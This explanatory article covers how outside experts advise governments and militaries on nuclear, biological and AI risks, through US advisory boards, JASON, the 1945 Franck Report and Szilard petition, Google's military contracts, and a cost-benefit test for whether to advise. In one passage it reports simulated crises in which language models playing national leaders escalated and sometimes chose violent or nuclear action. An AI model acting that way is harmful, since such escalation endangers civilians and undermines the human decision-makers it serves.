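# How non-governmental experts advise governments and militaries on the risks of new technology

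## Who gives outside advice on dangerous technology, and to whom

Governments and armed forces take much of their advice on dangerous technology from non-governmental experts, meaning people or organisations that advise a government, paid or unpaid, without being regular officials of it. Dangerous technology here means technology that could cause a catastrophe, chiefly nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). In a famous early case, in August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. In October 2026 a White House task force decided to commission a report on the risks of AI from a council of outside advisers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

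Governments need outside experts because neither side knows enough alone. People outside the state often understand a new technology best. University physicists understood nuclear fission before ministries did, and private companies build the most capable AI systems. But the government holds the files on what an adversary is building or what the army means to buy, and an expert who has never seen them can give advice that is technically correct but irrelevant. An official without the technical knowledge may not know what to ask. A White House meeting with AI companies on 3 December 2026 partly reflected this division. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that AI companies had made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. The government judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat",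 and the companies repeated that judgement.

### The advisers

Academic scientists usually advise part-time and keep their university salaries, so they risk less by giving an unwelcome answer. The best-known American example is JASON, a group of scholars who study technical questions, some of them secret, for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and other agencies. Around 20 atomic physicists founded it on their own initiative in January 1960, according to Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017). JASON insists on choosing its own members, as the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) points out. The department picks its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry.

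Research institutes have permanent staff and can study one question for years. Several private non-profit institutes in the US, including RAND and MITRE, run federally funded research centres, which do long-term research for a government agency under special contract rules. Under this arrangement a centre does not have to seek customers, but the agency that reads its reports also pays for them. The National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect their own successors, is more independent of its clients and works more slowly. According to a comparison in Nature, it prefers unclassified studies, does no research of its own and can take years to finish a report.

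A safety organisation is a private body, usually non-profit, whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of a technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington works on nuclear and biological dangers, and METR in California tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some testers are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have nearly the same access as its staff. They can learn things that a government would struggle to find out, but only while the company allows them access.

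Campaign groups openly seek a particular outcome. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of such groups, pressed for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt at the United Nations in 2017. A minister can guess what a campaign group will recommend, so its advice is useful for the evidence it includes. Many safety organisations also lobby for laws, so the line between them and campaign groups is blurred.

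Company executives know the technology because their firms make it, and they stand to gain or lose from government decisions. The Pentagon gave them a formal advisory role in 2016 through the Defense Innovation Board. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the businessman Michael Bloomberg among those who have been members. Executives also meet officials directly, and advice can be hard to separate from bargaining at these meetings. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials to discuss an AI accord that the companies had signed. According to the White House, the companies agreed there to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the month.

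These types fit some countries badly. In the Soviet Union, nearly every scientist was a state employee. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the weapons programme, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Sakharov's job made this inside advice, although nobody had asked for it.

### The clients

Defence ministries are the most regular seekers of advice about weapons, and their questions can be very narrow. The Pentagon's main science board scheduled a three-day closed meeting in May 2026 on whether to add test facilities on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, to an official list of major test ranges. The Federal Register notice, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), traces the question to a defence act, so the board was meeting for the Pentagon on a question from Congress.

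Outside experts also advise legislatures. A legislature does not command troops, but it votes the money, can order a study that the ministry would not have chosen, and can call experts to testify in public. A head of government can settle disputes between ministries, which no single minister can do, but has far less time to listen. The hardest client to advise is a treaty conference, where diplomats from many states negotiate on instructions from their capitals. Non-governmental groups can often attend, speak and hand out papers, but they have no vote. Many of the instructions are already fixed by the time the conference opens, so the groups have to do much of their persuading in the capitals beforehand.

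### What an adviser can and cannot do

An adviser can study a question, present findings to an official and argue for them, but the official makes the decision. An advisory committee is, by definition, a group with outside members that a government sets up or uses to obtain advice and that has no power to decide.

The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), the founding document of the board that took up the Kwajalein question, shows how tight the limits can be. The board works on specific written tasks from the Secretary of War, the Deputy Secretary or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It may not advise on individual purchases. A government officer must call or approve every meeting, approves the agenda, attends throughout and can adjourn the meeting. Subcommittees must take their findings to the full board and may not brief the department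 directly. According to the board's website, the full board votes on each completed study, and the Under Secretary typically signs and distributes the final report. The Under Secretary may therefore release a study that he or she also assigned.

Even advice that a government accepts may not last. The Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. Defense One noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them.

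Advisers need official permission, called a security clearance, to see classified information. Holders must keep that information secret, and the government can withdraw their clearance. A client, or a company that hosts an evaluator, may also have a redaction right, which lets it remove passages from a report before publication. Under both arrangements, advisers give up some freedom to speak in exchange for access.

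An adviser has a conflict of interest when money, career or loyalty gives them a reason to favour one answer. They may withdraw from the question (recusal) or receive official permission to take part anyway (a waiver). Capture occurs when advisers or officials gradually come to serve the interests of the body they advise or oversee. It is harder to spot than a conflict of interest and can happen to people who have broken no rule.

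### The American bodies and the law that governs them

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a US law of 1972, sets the rules for most committees that advise the executive branch. *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*, published by the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, gives a figure of about 1,000 committees in 2024. The law covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that a statute, the president or an agency establishes to obtain advice, or that the president or an agency uses for that purpose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the main duties in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2020). A committee must file a charter before it meets. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and there must be safeguards against undue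 influence by special interests or by the authority that appoints the members. A federal officer must chair or attend each meeting. The committee must announce its meetings at least fifteen days ahead, hold them in public and make its records available. There are large exceptions, and an agency can close a meeting that deals with classified matters. The law does not apply to groups made up wholly of federal employees, to committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, or to an individual executive who advises an official alone. GSA published the current detailed regulations in December 2025, in *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities*.

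The table lists the American bodies that matter most for military and catastrophic technology.

| Body | Founded | Client | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | 1956 | Secretary of Defense | Merged into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board |
| Defense Innovation Board | 2016 | Secretary of Defense | Merged into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board |
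| Science, Technology, and Innovation Board | 2026 | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of War | Active; charter runs to February 2028 |
| Defense Policy Board | 1985 | Secretary, Deputy Secretary and Under Secretary for Policy | Active; new members since mid-2026 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | 1990; re-established January 2025 | President | Active; first members of the present council named March 2026 |
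| JASON | 1960 | Pentagon and other agencies | Active; support order runs to February 2027 |
| Air Force Scientific Advisory Board | 1944 | Secretary of the Air Force | Active; 14 new members named July 2026 |

The largest recent change is the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, shown at the top of the table, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved on 29 January 2026. The Defense Science Board mostly wrote reports on specific problems for Congress and military leaders, while the Defense Innovation Board brought in ideas from business. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War gave speed as the reason for the merger and complained of an "alphabet‑soup era of indecisive overlapping groups". In a Federal Register notice of 19 February, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory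 Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026), the department announced that it would terminate the two old boards once the new one existed. It filed the new board's charter on 25 February.

The new board may have up to 40 members, who receive travel costs but no pay, and it had 33 by May, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. It is unclear whether the board will be faster, and its website still says a typical study takes about a year. Its charter lapses after two years unless the department renews it, though a section of a Senate bill listed by Bill Sponsor would make the board part of the law.

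The Defense Policy Board deals more with strategy than with technology. The Department of War lists its subjects as force structure, regional policy and the policy consequences of modernisation. The board has had less continuity than its founding date suggests. Hegseth removed the previous members in April 2025, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. He named 15 new ones on 29 June 2026, according to the date in the National Security Institute's *Thomas P. Feddo, NSI Fellow, Selected as Member of New Defense Policy* (2026).

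The White House had a similar delay. President Donald Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025 with room for up to 24 members, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The first 13 members, nearly all current or former heads of technology companies, were not named until March 2026, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Each of these panels therefore went about fourteen months without a working membership while AI was changing very fast.

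Ministers do not appoint or remove JASON's members, but the group needs a sponsor. The Pentagon tried to drop it in 2019, and Congress told the department to keep using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. JASON has about 70 members, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a May 2026 notice in which the Pentagon sought an organisation to manage the group's meetings, travel and security. The department planned to consider only federally funded research centres and their university counterparts, citing the need for unbiased research. MITRE now does this work under a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million, which runs to 28 February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). The charter of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board estimates that board's cost at $7.1 million a year. Both sums are very small for a defence budget, which suggests that money is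 seldom the real reason for closing such a body.

The armed services also keep their own advisers. The Air Force board, the oldest in the table, studies topics that the service's leaders choose and reviews the work of the Air Force's research laboratory, according to Smith's *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (2026).

### British, European and United Nations bodies

Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a small group of academic advisers, the Blackett Group, which Nature counted in 2017 among the groups most like JASON in size and speed. Such groups differ from JASON in that their sponsors created them and help choose their members.

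The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Many of its staff came from universities and AI companies, but they are now officials, so the institute is a government body rather than an outside adviser. Britain has in effect hired part of the outside knowledge it needed. The institute is a client or partner of safety organisations.

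The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025. They allow up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" without waiting for an official to ask, a power that the American boards in the table lack. The Commission still decides what to do about the alert.

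The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and report every year on what research shows about AI's risks and benefits, without prescribing policy. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, so governments need other sources of outside advice on autonomous weapons.

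## Deciding whether to advise a government or an army

Some experts refuse to serve on advisory boards and panels. Anyone invited to serve has to weigh the good their advice might do against how a government might use their name.

### The case for advising

Officials will usually decide with or without a particular expert, so it seems better that they decide with good information. But they sometimes ask for advice after they have made up their minds. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, liked the idea of a petition against dropping the atomic bomb on Japan, but felt that the military had settled the matter well before, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of nuclear history. Even when officials have decided whether to use a technology, they may still be undecided about when, where and with what safeguards. An expert can ask what is still open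 before agreeing to advise them.

Advice is also easier to adopt early. Before a ministry has signed contracts and trained troops, it can change course by rewriting a document. But as David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people understand a technology's harms least while it is new and easy to change. Early advisers therefore have to rely on forecasts, some of which will be wrong. They can allow for this by recommending steps that keep later choices open and are useful even if the forecast is wrong, such as a trial before deployment or a contract that expires.

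Sometimes outsiders are the only people who understand the hazard. Few people in the American government knew about the atomic bomb in early 1945, so some of the scientists building it felt obliged to speak up. This argument supports a duty to explain the hazard, but it does not show that scientists are good judges of what a government should do about it. Scientists can reply that nobody else is a better judge in a wholly new situation.

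### The case against advising

Advisers lend legitimacy to a decision even when officials ignore most of what they recommend. Officials can also adopt only part of a proposal, as they did when JASON suggested a sensor barrier in Vietnam instead of bombing and the armed forces used both. An adviser can limit the harm by publishing a dissent, but not if the advice is secret, so the risk of joining a panel depends heavily on whether its members may speak publicly afterwards.

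Capture is harder to guard against. Advisers get to know the officials, come to share their view of what is realistic, and want to keep their access. People who accept this risk often say that someone less scrupulous would take the seat if they refused, but accepting adds little if an equally careful expert would take it instead.

A warning can also help start the race it describes. Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Germany never built one, but the United States did. Physicists in several countries already understood fission, so some government would probably have built the weapon sooner or later. But a few years' delay can matter a great deal if diplomats use it well.

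Finally, advising takes time and can take away the freedom to speak, through security clearances or employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff by early November. An expert who never works inside such institutions avoids these restrictions but may have less to say. The scientists who wrote about the atomic bomb in June 1945 could do so only because they had worked on it.

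### June 1945

In May 1945 the new Interim Committee began to advise on atomic policy under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Nearly all its members were civilians, according to the Nuclear Museum. It had a scientific panel of four physicists who helped lead the bomb project: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

At the project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report for the committee, dated 11 June. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they first asked whether the United States could protect itself without an international agreement. They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists had understood it in 1940. The US could not corner the world's uranium either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union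 probably had its own. A bigger arsenal would not rule out a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first. The only protection left was to scatter American industry and the people of the big cities across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

The group then argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning might destroy any chance of an agreement to control nuclear weapons, because other countries would not trust a state that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. It recommended that the US instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies were then called. The US could still use the bomb on Japan later if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

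If an agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin as soon as the US showed that the bomb worked. The group thought that in that case the US should wait to use the bomb openly until it had a substantial stockpile, which would take five or six years. This second argument counts against a demonstration as well as an attack, so the case for a demonstration rested on hope of international control.

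Five days later Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised the opposite. The panel reported that some of its scientific colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought that immediate military use would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. The panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it.

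The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June. It wanted the US to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, according to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. It accepted only part of the panel's other recommendation, concluding that President Harry Truman should mention a new weapon to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference.

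The two groups were partly answering different questions. Franck and colleagues cared most about the world after the war. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement. The panel was thinking more about how to end the war, and it had a good point. An explosion in a desert would probably not have been enough, since Japan did not surrender in the three days between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

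But the panel also disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems, and whether a demonstration would move the Japanese government was such a problem. The Franck group made a similar disclaimer and then gave its own political advice. Neither disclaimer did much to limit what the scientists recommended. Officials found the panel's opinion useful, and Stimson quoted it on the lack of an alternative when he defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. By contrast, a military censor inked out a full sentence of the Franck Report and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand times".

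Szilard, who had been a member of the Franck group, tried again in July. In the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the US had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. In a letter sent round with an earlier draft (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*), Szilard wrote that scientists should go on record "however small the chance" of influence. He pointed out that many Americans blamed individual Germans for keeping silent under the Nazis, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by protesting, a risk the scientists did not face.

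Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Museum. The museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition* notes that neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a president would have listened. The signers took some risk. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists in the same archive file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates their jobs ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

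The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had already left. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with the weapon. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

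Rotblat's explanation of why the others stayed is one of the best descriptions of how experts keep working on a project without deciding whether they should. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists meant to join the debate about its use only after the test. Others put off the question until the end of the war. Some feared for their careers, and the majority were content to let other people decide. Each delay was reasonable enough, but by the end of the war the government had used the bomb.

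Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on it. Security officers produced a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets. When he refuted it, they conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had influence only later, in public, through a travelling exhibition on atomic energy and the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

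### Refusing in public

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician whose wartime work had helped to develop the theory of communication and control, refused publicly. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper he wrote for the government during the war, for use on guided missiles. Wiener declined in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not always an innocent act, and that the scientists who worked on the bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it.

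Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere and that his protest was only "pro forma", but he hoped that other scientists would read the letter and make their own decisions. His refusal rested partly on a forecast that proved wrong. He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home, but armies now use them to shoot down aircraft and other missiles.

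The Google staff who protested in 2018 had more power than Wiener because they were withholding their own labour. Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to The Spokesman-Review, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it promised to avoid many kinds of weapons and surveillance work (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The protest changed Google's conduct for some years, but the Pentagon carried on with Maven through other contractors.

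Google has since dropped the promise, removing the language on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*. When Love, Solon and Alba asked why, a spokesperson referred them to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Since April 2026 the Pentagon has been able to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

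Google's contract with the Pentagon includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful uses. Experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. One of them said that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. According to Financial Express, Google said in October that it checks public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policy and AI principles.

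About 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal before Google concluded it, and the number later reached about 1,000. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organise. Google's rivals were also willing to make such deals. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

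Persuasion from inside the company was no more successful. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), then a research scientist there, describes sending the head of DeepMind a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. The head passed it to senior policy staff, who did not use it.

### Pielke's four roles

Experts can choose the terms on which they advise, as well as whether to advise at all. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007).

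A *pure scientist* publishes findings and takes no interest in how officials use them. Someone who prefers this role should decline a seat on a panel, because panel members have to deal with decisions. A *science arbiter* answers officials' factual questions, such as how far a missile can fly, but does not tell them what to do. An expert who wants this role needs the questions in writing and must send back any that facts cannot settle.

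An *issue advocate* argues for a particular course of action. This role is respectable if the expert is open about it, and officials can then seek opposing views. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out a wide range of options, including ones the client dislikes, so officials can choose according to their own values. Pielke thought a group with varied views could do this better than one person. An expert who hopes to be a broker should therefore ask who else is on the panel and whether the client has already excluded some options.

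Pielke recommends that experts act as pure scientists or science arbiters when people share the same goals and the facts are fairly certain, and as advocates or brokers when people disagree about goals or the facts are very uncertain. He warns mainly against stealth advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as if the science required it.

The events of 1945 show how hard it is for advisers to stay in one role. The Interim Committee's panel acted briefly as a broker when it reported the range of opinion among scientists, then became an advocate in the same paragraph. Its statement that no demonstration was likely to end the war was phrased as a factual answer, as an arbiter would give, but it depended on a guess about Japanese politics. The Franck group were fairly open about being advocates.

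### Should AI researchers help with military AI?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a strong case for getting involved. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, so they have already made the choice they recommend. They argue that arms control reduced nuclear danger partly because inspectors could measure things. For example, a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

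No one has a comparable test for AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulated crises in which researchers had language models play national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A government that signed a treaty could not check whether a rival's system would behave this way. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers and arms control specialists have to develop the missing verification tools together, such as ways to monitor the computing power that armies devote to AI.

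Fujimoto and Benz also report serious objections. Inspection can expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies. The treaty against biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, despite decades of talks, and software is even easier to hide than germs. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz answer that these difficulties make the risk more urgent. That is true, but the problem may still be insoluble, and they do not show that AI researchers would succeed where diplomats have failed. They are more convincing on the narrower point that diplomats cannot build the technical tools themselves.

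Those who favor refusing argue that a supplier can see too little of how its technology is used. The Google employees who wrote to their chief executive in April 2026 argued that only a refusal of all classified work could guarantee that the company had no part in serious harm. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned, said that current models are "not robust enough" for military use and that Google has little ability to track what happens after it hands them over, according to Financial Express. If this is right, a promise of responsible use gives little assurance, because the company could not tell whether the Pentagon had kept it. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that permissive contracts signed now would be hard to tighten when the models become more capable.

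Refusing to work for the Pentagon may achieve little, because it can go to another supplier. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) partly answers this objection by proposing that institutions make the refusal, since a researcher who refuses alone may lose funding and promotion while the work goes on elsewhere. Universities could review military grants before accepting them, attach conditions to licences and protect staff who decline. An earlier paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), suggests a milder version in which students and junior researchers do classified work only if they opt in. Neither scheme helps much unless most leading institutions join. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic was the only major AI company to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and its competitors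 accepted them.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Kirsch objected to supplying models, but an engineer who refuses to supply a model can still tell a ministry why the model is unreliable. The decision is harder when advice would make a weapon more usable, because an expert who helps an army fix a dangerous fault may remove the army's best reason to delay using it.

### A break-even test

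A rough calculation can help an expert to compare these considerations. Advice is worth giving if

*p* × *H* > *q* × *L* + *W*

On the left, *p* is the chance that this adviser changes the decision for the better, and *H* is the harm avoided by that change. The right side gives the expected losses, where *q* is the chance that a harmful decision goes through only because the adviser's name is attached to it, *L* is the harm from that decision, and *W* is the value of the other work the adviser gives up. The test counts only consequences, so someone who agrees with Szilard that scientists should speak however slight their influence will not find it persuasive.

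Suppose a ministry considering an autonomous weapon invites an engineer to spend a year on a panel. The numbers here are invented. A bad decision would kill 1,000 people, so *H* and *L* are both 1,000. The engineer has a 2% chance of preventing it and a 0.5% chance of helping to bring it about, and could save 3 lives by doing other work. The expected benefit is 20 lives and the expected loss is 5 + 3 = 8, so the engineer should accept.

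| Input | Invented value | Value at which the answer changes | Size of change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision (*p*) | 2% | 0.8% | 2.5-fold |
| Chance of helping a bad decision through (*q*) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.4-fold |
| Harm at stake (*H* and *L* together) | 1,000 lives | 200 lives | 5-fold |
| Value of other work (*W*) | 3 lives | 15 lives | 5-fold |

The answer depends most on *p*, the chance of changing the decision. A smaller error in *p* than in any other estimate would reverse the result, and hardly anyone could tell a 2% chance from 0.8% in advance. The size of the catastrophe matters less than one might expect, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. When *H* and *L* are equal, the test becomes (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *W*. If the adviser is more likely to help a bad decision through than to prevent it, higher stakes strengthen the case for refusing.

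An expert can learn something about both probabilities before accepting. If the ministry can name the official who will read the advice and give the date of a decision it has not yet made, *p* is probably higher. A written right to publish a dissent lowers *q*.

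## Choosing between working inside and outside government

An expert who agrees to advise a government must choose how to do it. The options range from a temporary job in a ministry, where the expert sees secret files and takes orders, to a public report that no official requested. Insiders learn what the government is planning and can advise it before it decides, while outsiders can choose what to study and publish their conclusions.

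### Seven channels compared

The table shows how seven channels usually work in the United States, though individual contracts and charters differ.

| Channel | Who sets the question | Who pays | Secrets the adviser sees | Who may read the result | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing study group under contract | Agency and group together | Agencies, mostly study by study | Many | The sponsor, and the public if the sponsor agrees | The agency that holds the contract, or the group |
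| Chartered committee | The agency, the president or Congress | The agency; members are often unpaid | Some, in closed meetings | The public, except for secret parts | The agency or president, unless a statute protects it |
| Research centre | Mostly the sponsor; the centre can propose topics | Mostly the sponsor, sometimes donors | Many, project by project | The sponsor first, often the public later | The sponsor, by not renewing |
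| National academy study | Sponsor and academy agree a written task | Usually an agency | Usually few | Usually the public | The sponsor, by withholding money |
| Temporary post in government | The expert's superiors | The government or the home employer | Whatever the job requires | Colleagues and superiors | The government, or the expert by resigning |
| Testimony to a legislature | The legislative committee | Usually the witness or an employer | None in open session | The public | The committee, by not inviting the witness again |
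| Independent public report | The authors | The authors, an employer or donors | Usually none | Anyone | The authors and their funders |

When an agency writes the question that experts will answer, it can leave out subjects it does not want discussed, so it has less need to censor their report. If it asks only how to make a weapon more accurate, their answer will not cover whether to buy it. Experts should therefore check the wording of the question before they check the agency's redaction rights, which they tend to worry about.

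A temporary government post gives experts the most access but the least freedom. US agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profit bodies for up to two years at a time, and the home employer may keep paying them. In the 1960s, the analyst Seymour Deitchman took two years' leave from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, to be a special assistant in the Department of Defense. In that post, he recalled in *An Insider's Account*, he set up a research programme for American forces in Southeast Asia, something an outside adviser could only have recommended.

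The sponsor of a national academy study helps write the task, but the academy picks the committee and issues the report. This suits a sponsor who can wait for an answer and wants one that opponents will trust.

Testifying takes little effort and the testimony is immediately public, but a legislative committee chooses its witnesses and may give each only a few minutes to speak. Written evidence can go into more detail. In Britain anyone may send it to a parliamentary inquiry, and a House of Lords committee that reported on AI in weapons in December 2023 heard from academics and campaigners as well as officials.

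Nobody in government has to approve an independent report, so officials find it hard to block one, but they can still punish an author who works for the government. After Sakharov's essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968, the Soviet authorities removed him from secret work. A professional society can shield its members from some of this pressure by publishing a report itself, as the American Physical Society did in 1987 with its study of laser weapons.

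### How JASON works

JASON is a standing study group of scholars. Its own managers invite new members, who may stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, the incoming head, had belonged for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership, according to Nature. Long-serving members can remember earlier work that their sponsors may not know about, since officials change jobs. But choosing its own members may also make a group slow to change. Only about 10% of JASON's members in 2011 were women, and half were still physicists.

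Agencies brief the members at a few meetings during the academic year, and the members work together for about six weeks in summer. They have met in La Jolla, California, for many years. They want specific questions they can answer with equations and arguments from scientific principles. They do not advise on policy, and they doubt they can do useful social science. In 2004 members earned $850 a day, which Nature put at a tenth of the rate for industrial consulting.

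All JASON members hold top-secret clearances, and half to three-quarters of the group's studies are secret. The clearances matter because secret science gets little outside criticism. A small group of government scientists may work on a project for years without publishing, and hardly anyone else can find their mistakes. JASON members can read the files, and their university careers do not depend on the project. They once examined a plan for an army rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current instead of explosive. They concluded that nobody could make it small enough to fit on a tank, and the Pentagon ended the programme. One sponsor told Nature that an agency's own board might be too polite to reject such a technology and might recommend more research.

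Secrecy also makes JASON hard to judge. The group does not publicise its membership and its meetings are closed, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in a review of Ann Finkbeiner's 2006 history of the group. JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, either.

Since the 1960s, sponsors appear to have gained more control over which questions JASON studies. Deitchman recalled that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to give the group a block of money each year and let members choose the topics. The Pentagon had to agree to them, but he knew of none it had refused. By 2019, an official told Aftergood, agencies ordered studies under a master contract between the Pentagon and MITRE (*Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). This let any government agency use JASON, but it also let the office holding the master contract cut off access for all of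 them.

### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

By 1966 American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for about a year without stopping the flow of troops and supplies to the south. According to Deitchman, JASON members doubted that the bombing was achieving anything and asked, through a former White House science adviser, whether Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara would welcome a study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* credits McNamara with more of the initiative. According to the article, he asked the military about a barrier that other scientists had suggested, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would need six or seven divisions and up to 48 months. He then turned to JASON.

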